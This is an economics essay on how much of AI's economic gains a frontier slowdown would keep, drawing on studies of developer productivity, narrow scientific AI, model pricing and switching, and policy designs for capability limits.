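Demand may also limit growth. New apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and the share with fewer than ten ratings went from about 79 to 86 percent. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or users haven't found them. They also don't observe software that firms write for internal use, which may provide some of the economic benefit.

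*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that at first looks much better. The study followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer asked staff in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI. The measure was pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

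The two studies do not really conflict, because a pull request comes in the middle of the software development process. Demirer and colleagues also found large gains at that stage, about 150 percent for all three generations of tools combined. The study by He and colleagues did not measure how much the added code was worth to customers, and it attributes only part of the doubling to AI. Its main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46 percent.

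The company in the study had to change how it worked to handle the extra code. Pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by any person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Developers later reversed changes at the same rate as before, so the shift did no obvious damage. The company got past part of a human bottleneck by reorganising around AI. Other firms could do the same with existing models, though perhaps not as easily. Many established firms depend on old software, and even at this company, which paid for AI tools without limits on use, AI raised output by 44 percent in newer code collections but only by about 12 percent in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

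Eastwood reports similar advice from Mert Demirer, who suggests smaller teams and moving people to the stages where work piles up, neither of which requires a better model. But Demirer and his co-authors also expect some of the improvement to come from more capable tools that need less review or can take over later stages, and a frontier slowdown would delay those tools.

### Whether adoption would continue after a freeze

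The main objection to relying on existing AI's unused capability for growth is that adoption may have risen because models kept improving. If so, freezing the models would also hold back adoption, and the gains would be smaller than the spread of a fixed technology might suggest.

Demirer and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this objection. They studied only developers who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, within three weeks of its release, so new adopters could not account for changes in its effect over time. The agent's boost to commits shrank and then levelled off while Anthropic's Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were the newest models it used, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. The researchers conclude that the effect of supervised agents grew more because the models improved than because developers gained practice.

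The autocomplete data show something close to a small freeze in AI progress, because developers who adopted GitHub's tool in 2022 used essentially the same underlying model throughout the period studied. The increase in their commits shrank as they gained practice, from 61 percent in the first ten weeks to 36 percent in weeks 21 to 30, partly because people experiment heavily with a new tool at first. Still, 30 weeks is short compared with the decades that diffusion may take, and autocomplete gives a company less reason to reorganise than an agent does.

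By contrast, a study by He and colleagues found that a developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and rose further as their total use grew. It also found that AI users did not gain significantly more than non-users after any of three model releases. This suggests that people can get more from AI without new models, but the evidence is weak. Only 36 developers worked without AI after the last release, and the method could not detect any benefit that reached everyone at once. Productive developers may also use AI more because they have more work to do. In addition, the share of pull requests that the company attributed to AI rose fastest after the release of Opus 4.5.

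Some of the apparent effect of new models may come from the software around them. Thompson wrote that Opus 4.5 was so useful more because of changes to Claude Code's harness than because of the model release. In Demirer and colleagues' data, adoption of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, jumped in June 2025 when OpenAI gave it internet access, then stayed roughly stable through the releases of GPT-5 and two later models. Firms could keep making such software improvements during most frontier slowdowns.

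All this evidence concerns programmers, and most of it concerns how much AI helps people who already use it. It is less clear whether more firms would keep adopting AI if models stopped improving. The Census figures can't show this, because models improved throughout the period they cover. Adoption would probably continue, because firms can train staff and change procedures without a new model, but they would have less reason to extend AI to work that existing models do unreliably. A freeze might even encourage some firms to rebuild their procedures around current models, which they have reason to put off when they expect a much better model within months.

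The share of gains kept depends heavily on how widely firms use existing models. If those models could save a third of the time on a fifth of all work, but firms used them on only half of that work after a freeze, AI's gain after ten years would be about 4 instead of 8.5. The slowdown would then keep most of the gains only if full-speed growth stayed below about 2.5 percent.

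## What specialised systems can and cannot supply

If existing general models add too little to growth, narrow systems would have to supply much of the rest. In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre points out that some of the most capable AI systems, such as those that recognise speech, model scientific data or play games, are quite narrow and need far less computation than his caps would allow. He favours giving scientists tools instead of replacing them, writing that "we don't need AI to be a nuclear physicist" because the world already has nuclear physicists.

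Researchers have measured what such tools achieve in several fields, including protein science, weather forecasting and drug discovery.

### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which affects what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, report that working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In about five decades, scientists worked out about 150,000 shapes, covering fewer than 0.1 percent of known proteins.

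AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, predicts a protein's shape from the order of the amino acids in its chain. In a regular contest for such programs, judges treat a score of 90 out of 100 as equal to a laboratory result. Winners rarely scored above 40 until 2016, but AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 in 2020. By July 2022, DeepMind had published free predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

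Determining 200 million structures in laboratories, at $100,000 each, would have cost $20 trillion. Nobody would have paid that, so the cost of the laboratory work AI replaces is a poor measure of the predictions' value. A better measure is how scientists used them.

Hill and Stein found that scientists submitted experimental protein structures to the main public archive at about the same rate after AlphaFold 2's release as before. Many used its predictions to make experiments easier. In the most common method, scientists fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work backwards from the resulting pattern, which is faster if they can start from a similar structure. According to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), a summary of the same research, scientists became 21 percentage points more likely to use such a starting point when no related protein's structure had been solved.

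Basic research grew too. By 2024, the number of papers about proteins whose structures were unknown before AlphaFold had risen by more than 35 percent relative to papers about proteins whose structures were already known. Early drug research on the proteins with newly predicted structures showed no clear increase. The data are noisy and omit tests that drug companies never publish, but biologists usually have to establish that a protein matters in a disease before anyone invests in a drug for it.

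*AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) found larger effects. Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimental structures at a 45 to 49 percent higher rate, and clinical articles were twice as likely to cite papers linked to it. The same researchers published only 2.5 percent more papers. The study compared people with similar records, but the field's total output of structures barely changed, so part of the difference in submissions probably reflects which researchers adopted the tool. The Innovation Growth Lab, which carried out the study, says Google DeepMind supported it.

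### Weather forecasts

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run an AI system alongside its physics-based one since July 2025. The AI system produces 51 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions to show the range of possible weather. ECMWF (2025) reports that it beats physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20 percent, while running over 10 times faster and using about a thousandth of the energy. The centre still needs the older methods to turn observations into starting conditions for the AI forecasts and to provide finer detail, with a resolution of 9 kilometres instead of 31.

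In India, AI forecasts have already reached people who had little to guide them before. Farmers can lose their seed if they plant before the monsoon rains settle in, but planting late shortens the growing season. The Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025) reports that the agriculture ministry sent AI monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers that year. The monsoon reached the south early and then stalled on its way north. The forecasts predicted the pause three weeks ahead, and farmers received no other warning of it.

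The programme cost roughly $1 million, or about $0.027 per farmer. In four randomised trials of weather forecasts and related advice, farmers gained between $5 and $141 each. If all 38 million farmers had gained that much, the total would have been between $190 million and $5.4 billion, at least 185 times the cost. That is optimistic, because some farmers will have ignored the messages. Yet even the higher figure is only a little over 0.1 percent of India's annual output of roughly $4 trillion, so a narrow system can repay its cost many times over and hardly affect GDP.

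The forecasts also took a lot of human work. Extended-range monsoon forecasts had eluded scientists for at least 150 years, according to *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026), which tests how well six global AI models predict the local start of the rains. For the 2025 programme, researchers chose a definition of the monsoon's start that suited farmers, checked the models against 60 years of rain-gauge records, and combined several of the models. Others tested the wording of the messages with focus groups.

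### New drugs

Developing a drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026). AI has shortened the early part of that process. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* says the company takes 13 months on average to get from the start of a project to a molecule ready for clinical development, compared with an industry average of 2.5 to 4 years, which would save 1.4 to 2.9 years. Such comparisons can overstate the time saved, though. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* notes criticism that the widely quoted timeline for an earlier AI-designed molecule left out the time spent developing the model.

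The clinical trials take much longer. Phase 1 mainly tests whether a drug is safe, phase 2 whether it seems to work, and phase 3 whether it works in a larger group. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* estimates that the three phases together take an average of 10.8 years for cancer drugs and cost an average of $671 million, including the cost of failures.

Rentosertib, Insilico's drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, shows how far AI has come in drug development. The company used AI both to choose the protein the drug targets and to design the molecule. In a phase 2 trial, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20 millilitres. The trial was small, and AJMC reports an uncertainty range for the placebo group from a loss of 116 millilitres to a gain of 76. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced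 the start of a phase 3 trial in July. The trial will follow about 320 patients for 52 weeks, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*.

Close to 90 percent of AI-discovered drugs have passed phase 1, compared with a historical rate of 40 to 65 percent. Their success rate in phase 2 is about 40 percent, which is no better than usual. Critics quoted in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* suggest that AI projects mostly address well-understood biology, which makes safety problems less likely but doesn't make a drug effective. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists several setbacks, including a drug from Recursion Pharmaceuticals that showed limited efficacy.

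By October 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved any AI-discovered drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The tracker also gives the FDA's figures for drugs in general. About 70 percent pass phase 1, 33 percent of those pass phase 2, and 25 to 30 percent of those pass phase 3, so about 6 percent pass all three. If AI raised the phase 1 rate to 90 percent and left the others unchanged, about 8 percent would pass all three. That is a useful gain of almost a third, but far from the cure for most major diseases that Amodei hopes for.

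A frontier slowdown might still set medicine back less than this suggests, because drugs designed by general autonomous AI would need trials too. A trial measuring whether patients' lungs improve over a year would still take at least a year. More capable AI would help most if it understood disease well enough to choose better targets and so reduce phase 2 failures, which narrow tools have not yet done.

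### A bundle of services in place of one general agent

AI for proteins, weather and drugs leaves most kinds of work untouched. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler describes how a large collection of bounded systems might cover nearly all of it. In his model, called Comprehensive AI Services, each system performs a task such as translating a text or designing a machine part. When somebody needs a task done that no existing system covers, services built for development design, train and test a new one. People set the goals and can monitor the results. Some of these systems are agents, but the model does not need a single agent that does everything.

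Such a bundle would not count as narrow, even if each service in it did. Drexler makes this point in the slides of *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019): "Automated service development is general intelligence". In a talk for EA Global (2018), he explained that "comprehensive" in CAIS plays the same role as "general" in AGI. Similarly, Aguirre would keep every component of his composite systems well short of AGI, but he describes the combined system as highly general and highly capable.

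How much of the bundle would survive a frontier slowdown depends on who builds the services. If people build them, developers could continue during a slowdown, but they would have to notice and fill each gap themselves, so coverage would grow slowly. If AI builds them, coverage could grow very fast, but Drexler expects the same process to automate AI research and speed up AI progress, which a frontier slowdown is meant to restrain.

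If people have to direct every service, their time limits how fast output can grow. If they don't, the bundle can do most human work on its own, which makes it general autonomous AI with an unusual structure. Drexler wanted to show that AI could become very capable without a single agent pursuing goals of its own. That may be true, but it doesn't show that giving up general autonomous AI would sacrifice little of AI's economic gains.

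### Why many tasks never get their own system

A narrow system needs data, developers and enough users to recover what it cost to build. If one costs $2 million to build and saves $20 per use, it breaks even after 100,000 uses. A parcel company that plans routes all day could reach that number within months. For a task that comes up twice a week in each of 50 offices, it would take about 19 years. A general model spreads its cost over every task it can do, so it can be worth using even for a task that comes up only once.

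Data can be the largest cost of a specialised system. AlphaFold 2 learned from the public archive of laboratory structures. At $100,000 each, the 150,000 structures known by then had cost other people about $15 billion to determine. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson conclude that AI can enable progress when a bottleneck problem is clearly defined and the data already exist. Much everyday work is not clearly defined and has no existing data to learn from.

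Even scientists spend much of their time on a mixture of small tasks. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett examine 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job, including handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples, planning studies, teaching and applying for grants. They judge that only 6 of the 14 can be done with abstract reasoning alone, such as writing or mathematics. A program that predicts protein shapes would help with perhaps one or two of them.

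This is a bigger problem for a policy that allowed only narrow AI than for a frontier slowdown, because under a slowdown people could still use existing general models for small tasks that would never justify a system of their own. General models can also write much of the code for a new narrow system, which lowers its cost and makes more such systems worth building.

### Where general models have overtaken specialised ones

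In work that depends on language and reasoning, general models have matched or passed specialised systems. In July 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialised programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. The programs scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal. A year later, a version of Google's general model Gemini worked from the new problems in ordinary English, finished within the official four and a half hours and scored 35, enough for gold.

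The problems were different, and DeepMind had given that version of Gemini extra training in mathematics, so some of its success came from specialisation. But DeepMind built that specialisation on a general model. Drexler noted in 2019 that extensive knowledge of the world can improve translation. Someone who understands what a contract is for will translate it better than someone who knows only the two languages. The same reasoning applies to many other tasks.

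Small specialised models still beat larger general models on some tasks. In *Less is More* (2025), Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a tiny network on visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI benchmark. It solved 45 percent of the puzzles in the benchmark's first version, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro and several other general models, though it was less than a ten-thousandth of their size. The best general models of the time scored higher, and the network could only solve puzzles. Weather forecasting and protein structure prediction suit specialised systems better, because developers have large archives of measurements to train them on and a clear way to check the answers.

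Under a frontier slowdown, narrow systems could keep improving in fields with good measurements, but they would be a poor substitute for better general models in office work. Developers might get further by giving existing general models extra training for particular jobs, if the rules allowed it.

### How much research adds to growth

Erdil and Barnett argue that research and development (R&D) contributes less to growth than people assume, though many hopes for narrow AI rest on faster science. They cite official US estimates for 1988 to 2022, when output per hour of work grew by about 1.9 percent a year and total factor productivity by about 0.8 percent. Private R&D contributed only 0.2 percentage points a year. Public R&D added roughly as much, so together they contributed about 0.4 points, or about a fifth of the growth in output per hour. About half of that growth came from more capital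 per worker, and much of the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

Ordinary work is a much larger target for automation than R&D. Erdil and Barnett say the US economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for R&D. They estimate that a given percentage increase in labour raises output about five times as much as the same percentage increase in R&D. They agree that AI able to automate R&D completely would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. But they think it would need such broad abilities, including running long projects and handling equipment, that it could do most other jobs as well. A slowdown that prevented such general autonomous AI would therefore lose that gain.

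The main reply is that research benefits many people who never paid for it, because competitors copy new products and later inventors build on them. Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers, in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020), estimated that a dollar spent on innovation returns at least four dollars to society on average, even on conservative assumptions. Erdil and Barnett accept that most of the benefit of R&D goes to others, and their estimates try to include it. They differ from Jones and Summers mostly on how much productivity growth comes from R&D. Jones and Summers start by crediting innovation spending with the economy's productivity growth, while Erdil and Barnett credit R&D with about half of total factor productivity growth.

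Growth accounts can also understate research's contribution to growth because they count capital separately, even though firms buy new machines partly because new technology makes them worth buying. In a standard growth model where capital earns 35 percent of income, each percentage point of total factor productivity growth eventually adds 1 ÷ 0.65, or about 1.5 percentage points, to output growth.

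The table shows how much these choices matter. It uses the same baseline as the earlier tables and assumes that narrow AI makes all research 50 percent more productive from the first year. That assumption is generous, given the 2.5 percent rise in papers among AlphaFold 2's users, although papers are a crude measure of productivity.

| What research contributes to growth today | Points a year | Points added by narrow AI | AI's gain after ten years | Retained share if full speed means 2.8% growth |
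|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of TFP growth, as Erdil and Barnett estimate | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 19% |
| Half of TFP growth, with the capital it attracts | 0.6 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 29% |
| All TFP growth | 0.8 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 39% |
| All TFP growth, with the capital it attracts | 1.2 | 0.6 | 7.2 | 59% |

Narrow research tools would keep most of the gain by themselves only under the most favourable assumptions. The rows that include capital are too high for a single decade, because firms take many years to build up capital. If full speed meant 10 percent growth, the retained share would be only about 5 percent even in the last row. Narrow tools do better as a supplement. Adding the 0.27 points a year that executives expect from AI in general would raise the first row's retained share from 19 to 46 percent.

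Erdil and Barnett reply that even if R&D explained all TFP growth, a given percentage increase in R&D would raise output only about half as much as the same increase in labour. This supports their view that automating ordinary work is worth more than automating research. Research tools may still be a good investment, particularly in medicine, where much of the benefit is not counted in GDP.

The spillovers also mean that companies have too little reason to build these tools. DeepMind gave its protein predictions away, and monsoon forecasts are hard to sell to farmers who share them with their neighbours. Aguirre proposes a national programme of AI for science, run by US research agencies. A government that slowed frontier AI would probably need a similar programme, because companies on their own would not build many of the most valuable narrow systems.

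## How well older and cheaper models replace the newest

Slowing only frontier AI would keep most of AI's economic gains if older models could do nearly everything useful that the newest general models can. Business purchases in the summer of 2026 seem to support that premise. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* called Anthropic's Fable 5 the best AI model ever to reach the market. Yet a month after its launch, Fable 5 made up only 6 percent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4 percent of their spending on the company's models. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies charge by the token.

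### Buyers choose cheaper models but rarely old ones

Fable 5 costs $10 per million tokens it reads and $50 per million it writes. In July, businesses spent more than three times as much on Opus 4.8, from Anthropic's previous generation, as on Fable, according to Ramp figures that Willison (2026) quotes in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. Late that month, Anthropic released Opus 5 at half Fable's price. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic says Opus 5 comes close to Fable, and *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* says it scored slightly higher than Fable on an index of test results. Businesses were soon spending more on Opus 5 than on Fable.

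These buyers turned down the most expensive model, but many chose an even newer one. If a frontier slowdown had begun in June, Anthropic could not have released Opus 5. Its customers would have had to pay twice as much for similar quality or stay with Opus 4.8.

OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. In August 2026 the investor Tunguz calculated that the six models behind most of its traffic delivered about 77 percent of the best models' performance for 2.5 percent of Fable 5's cost. The best models of the previous November reached only 60 percent of the August level, so the popular cheap models were better, on average, than anything available nine months earlier.

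Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured how quickly buyers on OpenRouter switch models. A typical frontier model loses half of its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period and 96 percent within a year, mostly to newer models from rival companies. Its revenue in dollars hardly changes, because the market grew about twelvefold over the same period. A model's share of use halves in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but does not fall in translation.

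Fast switching shows that buyers notice improvements, but not how much those improvements are worth. A two-year-old model answers a question exactly as it did when it was new. It loses customers only because something better is for sale, and on OpenRouter a customer can switch by changing one line of code. During a complete freeze, existing models would keep most of their customers because nothing better would arrive.

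Zhang and colleagues also estimated how strongly buyers respond to capability and price. A model that is more capable by one standard deviation across models, roughly a year's improvement in the models in use, gets about 15 times the share. Cutting a model's price to a tenth would raise its share only about fivefold, though the true response to price is probably larger, because expensive models may have advantages that tests miss. This is still evidence that a year's progress matters a great deal to these buyers, although firms that have built a model into their procedures switch more slowly.

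Spending data also show that buyers still value better models. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rose from 31 to 78 percent of OpenRouter's tokens between December 2025 and late November 2026. Yet closed models, which only their developers and chosen partners can run, still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending. Buyers therefore paid roughly eight to ten times as much per token for closed models, which few would do if open models were nearly as good for the same work.

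Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the most capable model families' share of tokens among Ramp's customers fell from a peak of 53 percent in August to 45 percent in September, partly because firms made cheaper models the default for their staff. But those families still accounted for 69.5 percent of spending in October, according to Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

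Engineering teams account for 72 percent of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Customer support's share rose from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October, and Kharazian expects that kind of work to rely on cheaper, faster models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar division a year earlier, with programmers using models close to the frontier and people who wanted translation or role-play choosing much weaker ones. Older models may therefore be good enough for much of the work that firms have only begun to give to AI.

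Purchases can't show what a better model would add in jobs that no existing model does well enough to be worth buying. A small gain in reliability can make a long task feasible. If a single mistake ruins a 50-step task, a model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time finishes 36 percent of such tasks, and one that is right 99 percent of the time finishes 61 percent. Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, reports that mid-tier models deliver 90 percent of the best models' capability at a sixth of the cost, but this does not mean they deliver 90 percent of the economic value.

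### Why prices understate the value of a better model

Suppose two companies sell equally good models for $5 per task, and either model saves a firm $100 of work per task. One company then releases a model that saves $120. It could charge up to $25 per task for the new model, but if the other company matches it within weeks, competition pushes the price back towards $5. The firm is then about $20 better off per task, but the price doesn't reflect that gain.

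On OpenRouter, the price of a given level of quality falls by 71 percent a year, according to Zhang and colleagues, mostly because new models offer more for the same money. Sellers seldom cut the posted prices of existing models. Zhang and colleagues also estimate that the part of a developer's extra profit from a better model that comes at rivals' expense is about three-quarters of the benefit that buyers receive without paying for it. If their model of the market is right, a better AI model is worth more to the economy than to the company that builds it.

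Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that US consumers get $172 billion a year in value from generative AI beyond what they pay for it. Nobody knows how much of that value depends on the newest models.

Prices still give some information about individual buyers. If a firm refuses to pay double for Fable 5, the extra capability is worth less to it than the extra cost. For a firm that does pay, the benefit is at least the extra cost and may be larger. To measure the benefit, researchers have to give people different models and record what they produce.

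### Experiments with older and newer models

Ali Merali, an economist at Yale University, has run two such experiments. In the first, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), Merali gave 300 professional translators either one of 13 models or no AI. Each tenfold increase in a model's training compute cut the time per task by 12.3 percent and raised the quality of the translations. Merali estimated that a model with a tenth of the largest model's training compute would deliver 73 percent of its benefit, and one with a hundredth would deliver 55 percent.

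Training compute grew about sixfold a year among the models in Merali's second experiment, so a tenfold difference in compute corresponds to about 15 months of progress. People using a model 15 months behind the frontier would then keep nearly three-quarters of the benefit of a frontier model. The estimate leaves out improvements in training methods, so the true share is probably lower.

The second experiment, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), covered a wider range of work. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks that took about 26 minutes on average, such as revising a report or evaluating a vendor's contract. Using one of the 13 models tested raised their basic earnings per minute by 81 percent, largely because they finished sooner. Each additional year of model progress cut the time per task by another 8 percent. The yearly improvement was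 smaller for tasks that needed several steps with outside tools, and might have been due to chance. However, participants had only a plain chatbot, without the software that lets newer models act as agents.

An 8 percent improvement is much less than the 81 percent that people gained from having any model at all, but it compounds. Merali estimated that if models kept improving at this rate, AI would raise US productivity by about 20 percent over a decade. With no further progress in the models, the same formula gives about 9 percent.

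The retained share depends heavily on how one measures the gain. Merali counts the extra work people can do in the same time, which assumes the economy can use several times as many reports and analyses. If it needs only the same number, the gain is the time saved, which cannot exceed 100 percent. The table applies both methods to Merali's results. It assumes that firms use AI on the same tasks in either case and that the 8 percent yearly improvement continues at full speed.

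| How to count the gain on a task | With existing models | After ten more years of progress | Retained share after five years | Retained share after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra work in the same time | 81% | 317% | 46% | 26% |
| Time saved on the same work | 45% | 76% | 70% | 59% |

By the second method, a ten-year halt would keep most of the gains. The actual share probably lies between the two methods' estimates, because people buy more of a service when it gets cheaper, but only up to a limit. The 81 percent is an average over all 13 models, including weak ones, so the best existing models probably keep somewhat more than the table shows.

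Graders in the same experiment also scored the quality of the work. On tasks that didn't require outside tools, unaided professionals averaged 3.5 out of 7 and professionals with AI about 4.35, whichever model they had. But when the models worked alone, quality rose with training compute, and the best ones scored above 6. People improved the drafts of weak models but made those of strong models worse.

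This supports the premise that the newest models add little beyond speed in supervised work, but it is evidence against it in unsupervised work, because much of a better model's advantage appeared only when nobody edited its answers. Firms that let AI work alone would lose more from a frontier slowdown than firms that keep a person in charge of each document. Unsupervised work is also becoming a larger part of AI use. On OpenRouter, accounts that behave like agents sent 19 percent of tokens in December 2025 and 79 percent in November 2026, although people may closely supervise some of them.

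### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government unintentionally and briefly tested what happens when customers lose the newest models. On June 12 it used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both for everyone, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn 2026). The government lifted the controls at the end of the month, according to DW, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

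Nobody appears to have published data on which models customers used during those 19 days. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration in the cybersecurity and technology industries but gives no usage figures. The closest thing to a measurement is in the Financial Times article *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*, which says that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the restrictions, and then rebounded. Willison quotes the article's figures for Anthropic's annualised revenue, which were $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July.

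A 38 percent rise in revenue in two months suggests that the withdrawal did little lasting harm to Anthropic's business, but it is weak evidence about a frontier slowdown. The models had been on public sale for only three days, according to The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners*, so few customers had come to depend on them. Revenue also measures Anthropic's loss rather than its customers' losses, and some customers may have put off work for three weeks. In a long slowdown, most of the loss would come from the absence of models that nobody had yet built, and customers would not know what those models could have done for them.

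### What non-frontier AI takes from the frontier

The table above holds non-frontier AI fixed, but developers could keep improving smaller and cheaper models even if the frontier stopped advancing. How much these models would improve depends partly on how much of their past progress came from the frontier.

One link between frontier models and cheaper ones is distillation, in which developers collect a large model's answers to many questions and train a small model to produce similar ones. The small model acquires some of the large one's skill at a much lower running cost. Methods also spread to cheaper models when companies publish them or rivals copy them. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that China could close much or all of its gap with the US overnight by distilling American models, stealing them or copying secret methods. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues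 (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect a US slowdown to slow China as well, since Chinese companies would have less capable models to learn from.

After a freeze, developers could still distill the best existing models into smaller ones, but the smaller models would gradually catch up and then gain nothing more from distillation. Ramp describes open-weight models as only a few months behind the best closed ones. If that is right, distillation could add only a few months' worth of capability, though it could make that capability far cheaper to use.

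A freeze on frontier AI would probably also leave non-frontier AI with fewer new chips, because cloud companies are investing partly in the expectation of better models. The four largest in the US planned to spend about $325 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 exceeded $500 billion, according to Zhang and colleagues.

Some savings would offset part of this. Zhang and colleagues estimate that at least three-quarters of what companies spend on new models each year goes only to replacing models that competitors have made obsolete. In a freeze, companies would no longer need to spend that money, and each existing model could earn money for years instead of months. But those earnings would not last long if cheap open-weight models caught up, because competition would push prices down towards the cost of running the models. The same study's model of the market implies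 that closed models would keep losing customers to improving open ones even if every closed-model company stopped improving its models.

### What could keep improving without it

Some kinds of progress depend less on the frontier. Engineers can make chips cheaper, run a given model with less computation, and write better software around existing models. A plan like Larsen and Dean's would also give customers more compute. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the price of using language models had fallen 600-fold by March 2026, and that each major open-source release led closed-model companies to cut their prices.

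Lower AI prices save little when a person does most of the work. If an hour of an analyst's time costs $50 and the AI assistance costs $1, halving the AI's price saves about 1 percent of the total. Lower prices matter much more for autonomous agents, which repeatedly reread their own earlier work. In October 2026, the average request from an agent on OpenRouter contained about 86,000 tokens, 24 times as many as one from a person. Cheaper tokens, like extra compute, would let firms run more agents for longer.

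Better training methods could add more. Merali attributes about 56 percent of the yearly improvement to more training compute and 44 percent to better methods, though the data are too noisy to be confident of that split. If a slowdown stopped the growth of training compute while methods kept improving at the same rate, task times would fall by about 3.5 percent a year instead of 8. After ten years, the retained share would be 50 percent instead of 26 counting extra work, and 80 percent instead of 59 counting time saved. This estimate is optimistic because companies develop many of their methods while building frontier models and need large amounts of compute to test them.

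### The problem with a fixed line

If methods keep improving, models will become more capable even without more training compute, and eventually a permitted model will match the ones the policy was meant to prevent. Open-weight models that were a few months behind the frontier might reach that level soon after a freeze, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A government could stop this by restricting all models, including small ones, but non-frontier AI would then stop becoming more capable, and the policy would keep a smaller share of AI's economic gains.

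How serious this dilemma is depends on what the policy limits. A cap on training compute is comparatively easy to check, but it weakens as methods improve. To hold capability steady, a government would have to keep lowering the cap, which would cancel most of the benefit of better methods. A limit on capability avoids that problem, since developers could still make permitted models cheaper and faster. But once all models had reached the limit, further gains would have to come from lower costs and wider use.

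Lifland and colleagues suggest several designs. The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies might have to spend all their compute on serving customers. Taken literally, this would leave them no compute to train even small models. In a less strict version, at least 70 percent of compute would go to customers and 25 percent to safety research whose results companies must publish. The government would measure models' capabilities and adjust those minimums, so it would control the speed of progress without setting a permanent limit.

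They also suggest limiting which models companies may use to automate AI research, perhaps to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Customers could still use newer models for other work, so this rule would probably harm the rest of the economy less than a general freeze.

Lifland and colleagues prefer a design that limits risk instead of capability. Independent assessors would judge how dangerous each company's work was, and companies could continue as long as they stayed below a set level. A model that made fewer accounting mistakes might pass easily, while one that was better at attacking computer systems might not. This design comes closest to escaping the dilemma because it would allow useful improvements that add little danger. But it would be hard to apply because the same general abilities often help with both kinds of work, and Lifland and colleagues admit that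 the assessments would be subjective.

A limit that rises over time would also keep more of the gains. If it let models improve at half the full-speed rate, then after ten years people would have the models they would otherwise have had after five. Using Merali's figures, this would retain 55 percent of the gains measured by extra work, or 84 percent measured by time saved, compared with 26 and 59 percent under a complete halt. But a limit that keeps rising will eventually allow general autonomous AI, so a policy meant to prevent such AI would have to stop raising the limit before then.

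## Why growth theory ties very fast growth to general autonomous AI

Stopping AI before it becomes both general and autonomous would give up little of the economic gain if people working with tools could produce almost as much as AI working alone. Growth theory gives reasons to doubt that they could, because work that only people are allowed or able to do limits how much the rest of the economy can grow.

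### How supervision limits output

Suppose an accountant spends ten hours on each set of company accounts, nine preparing it and one checking it. If a tool does the preparation instantly and at almost no cost, the accountant can finish ten sets in the time one used to take. Improving the tool further would not raise that number, because each set still needs an hour of checking.

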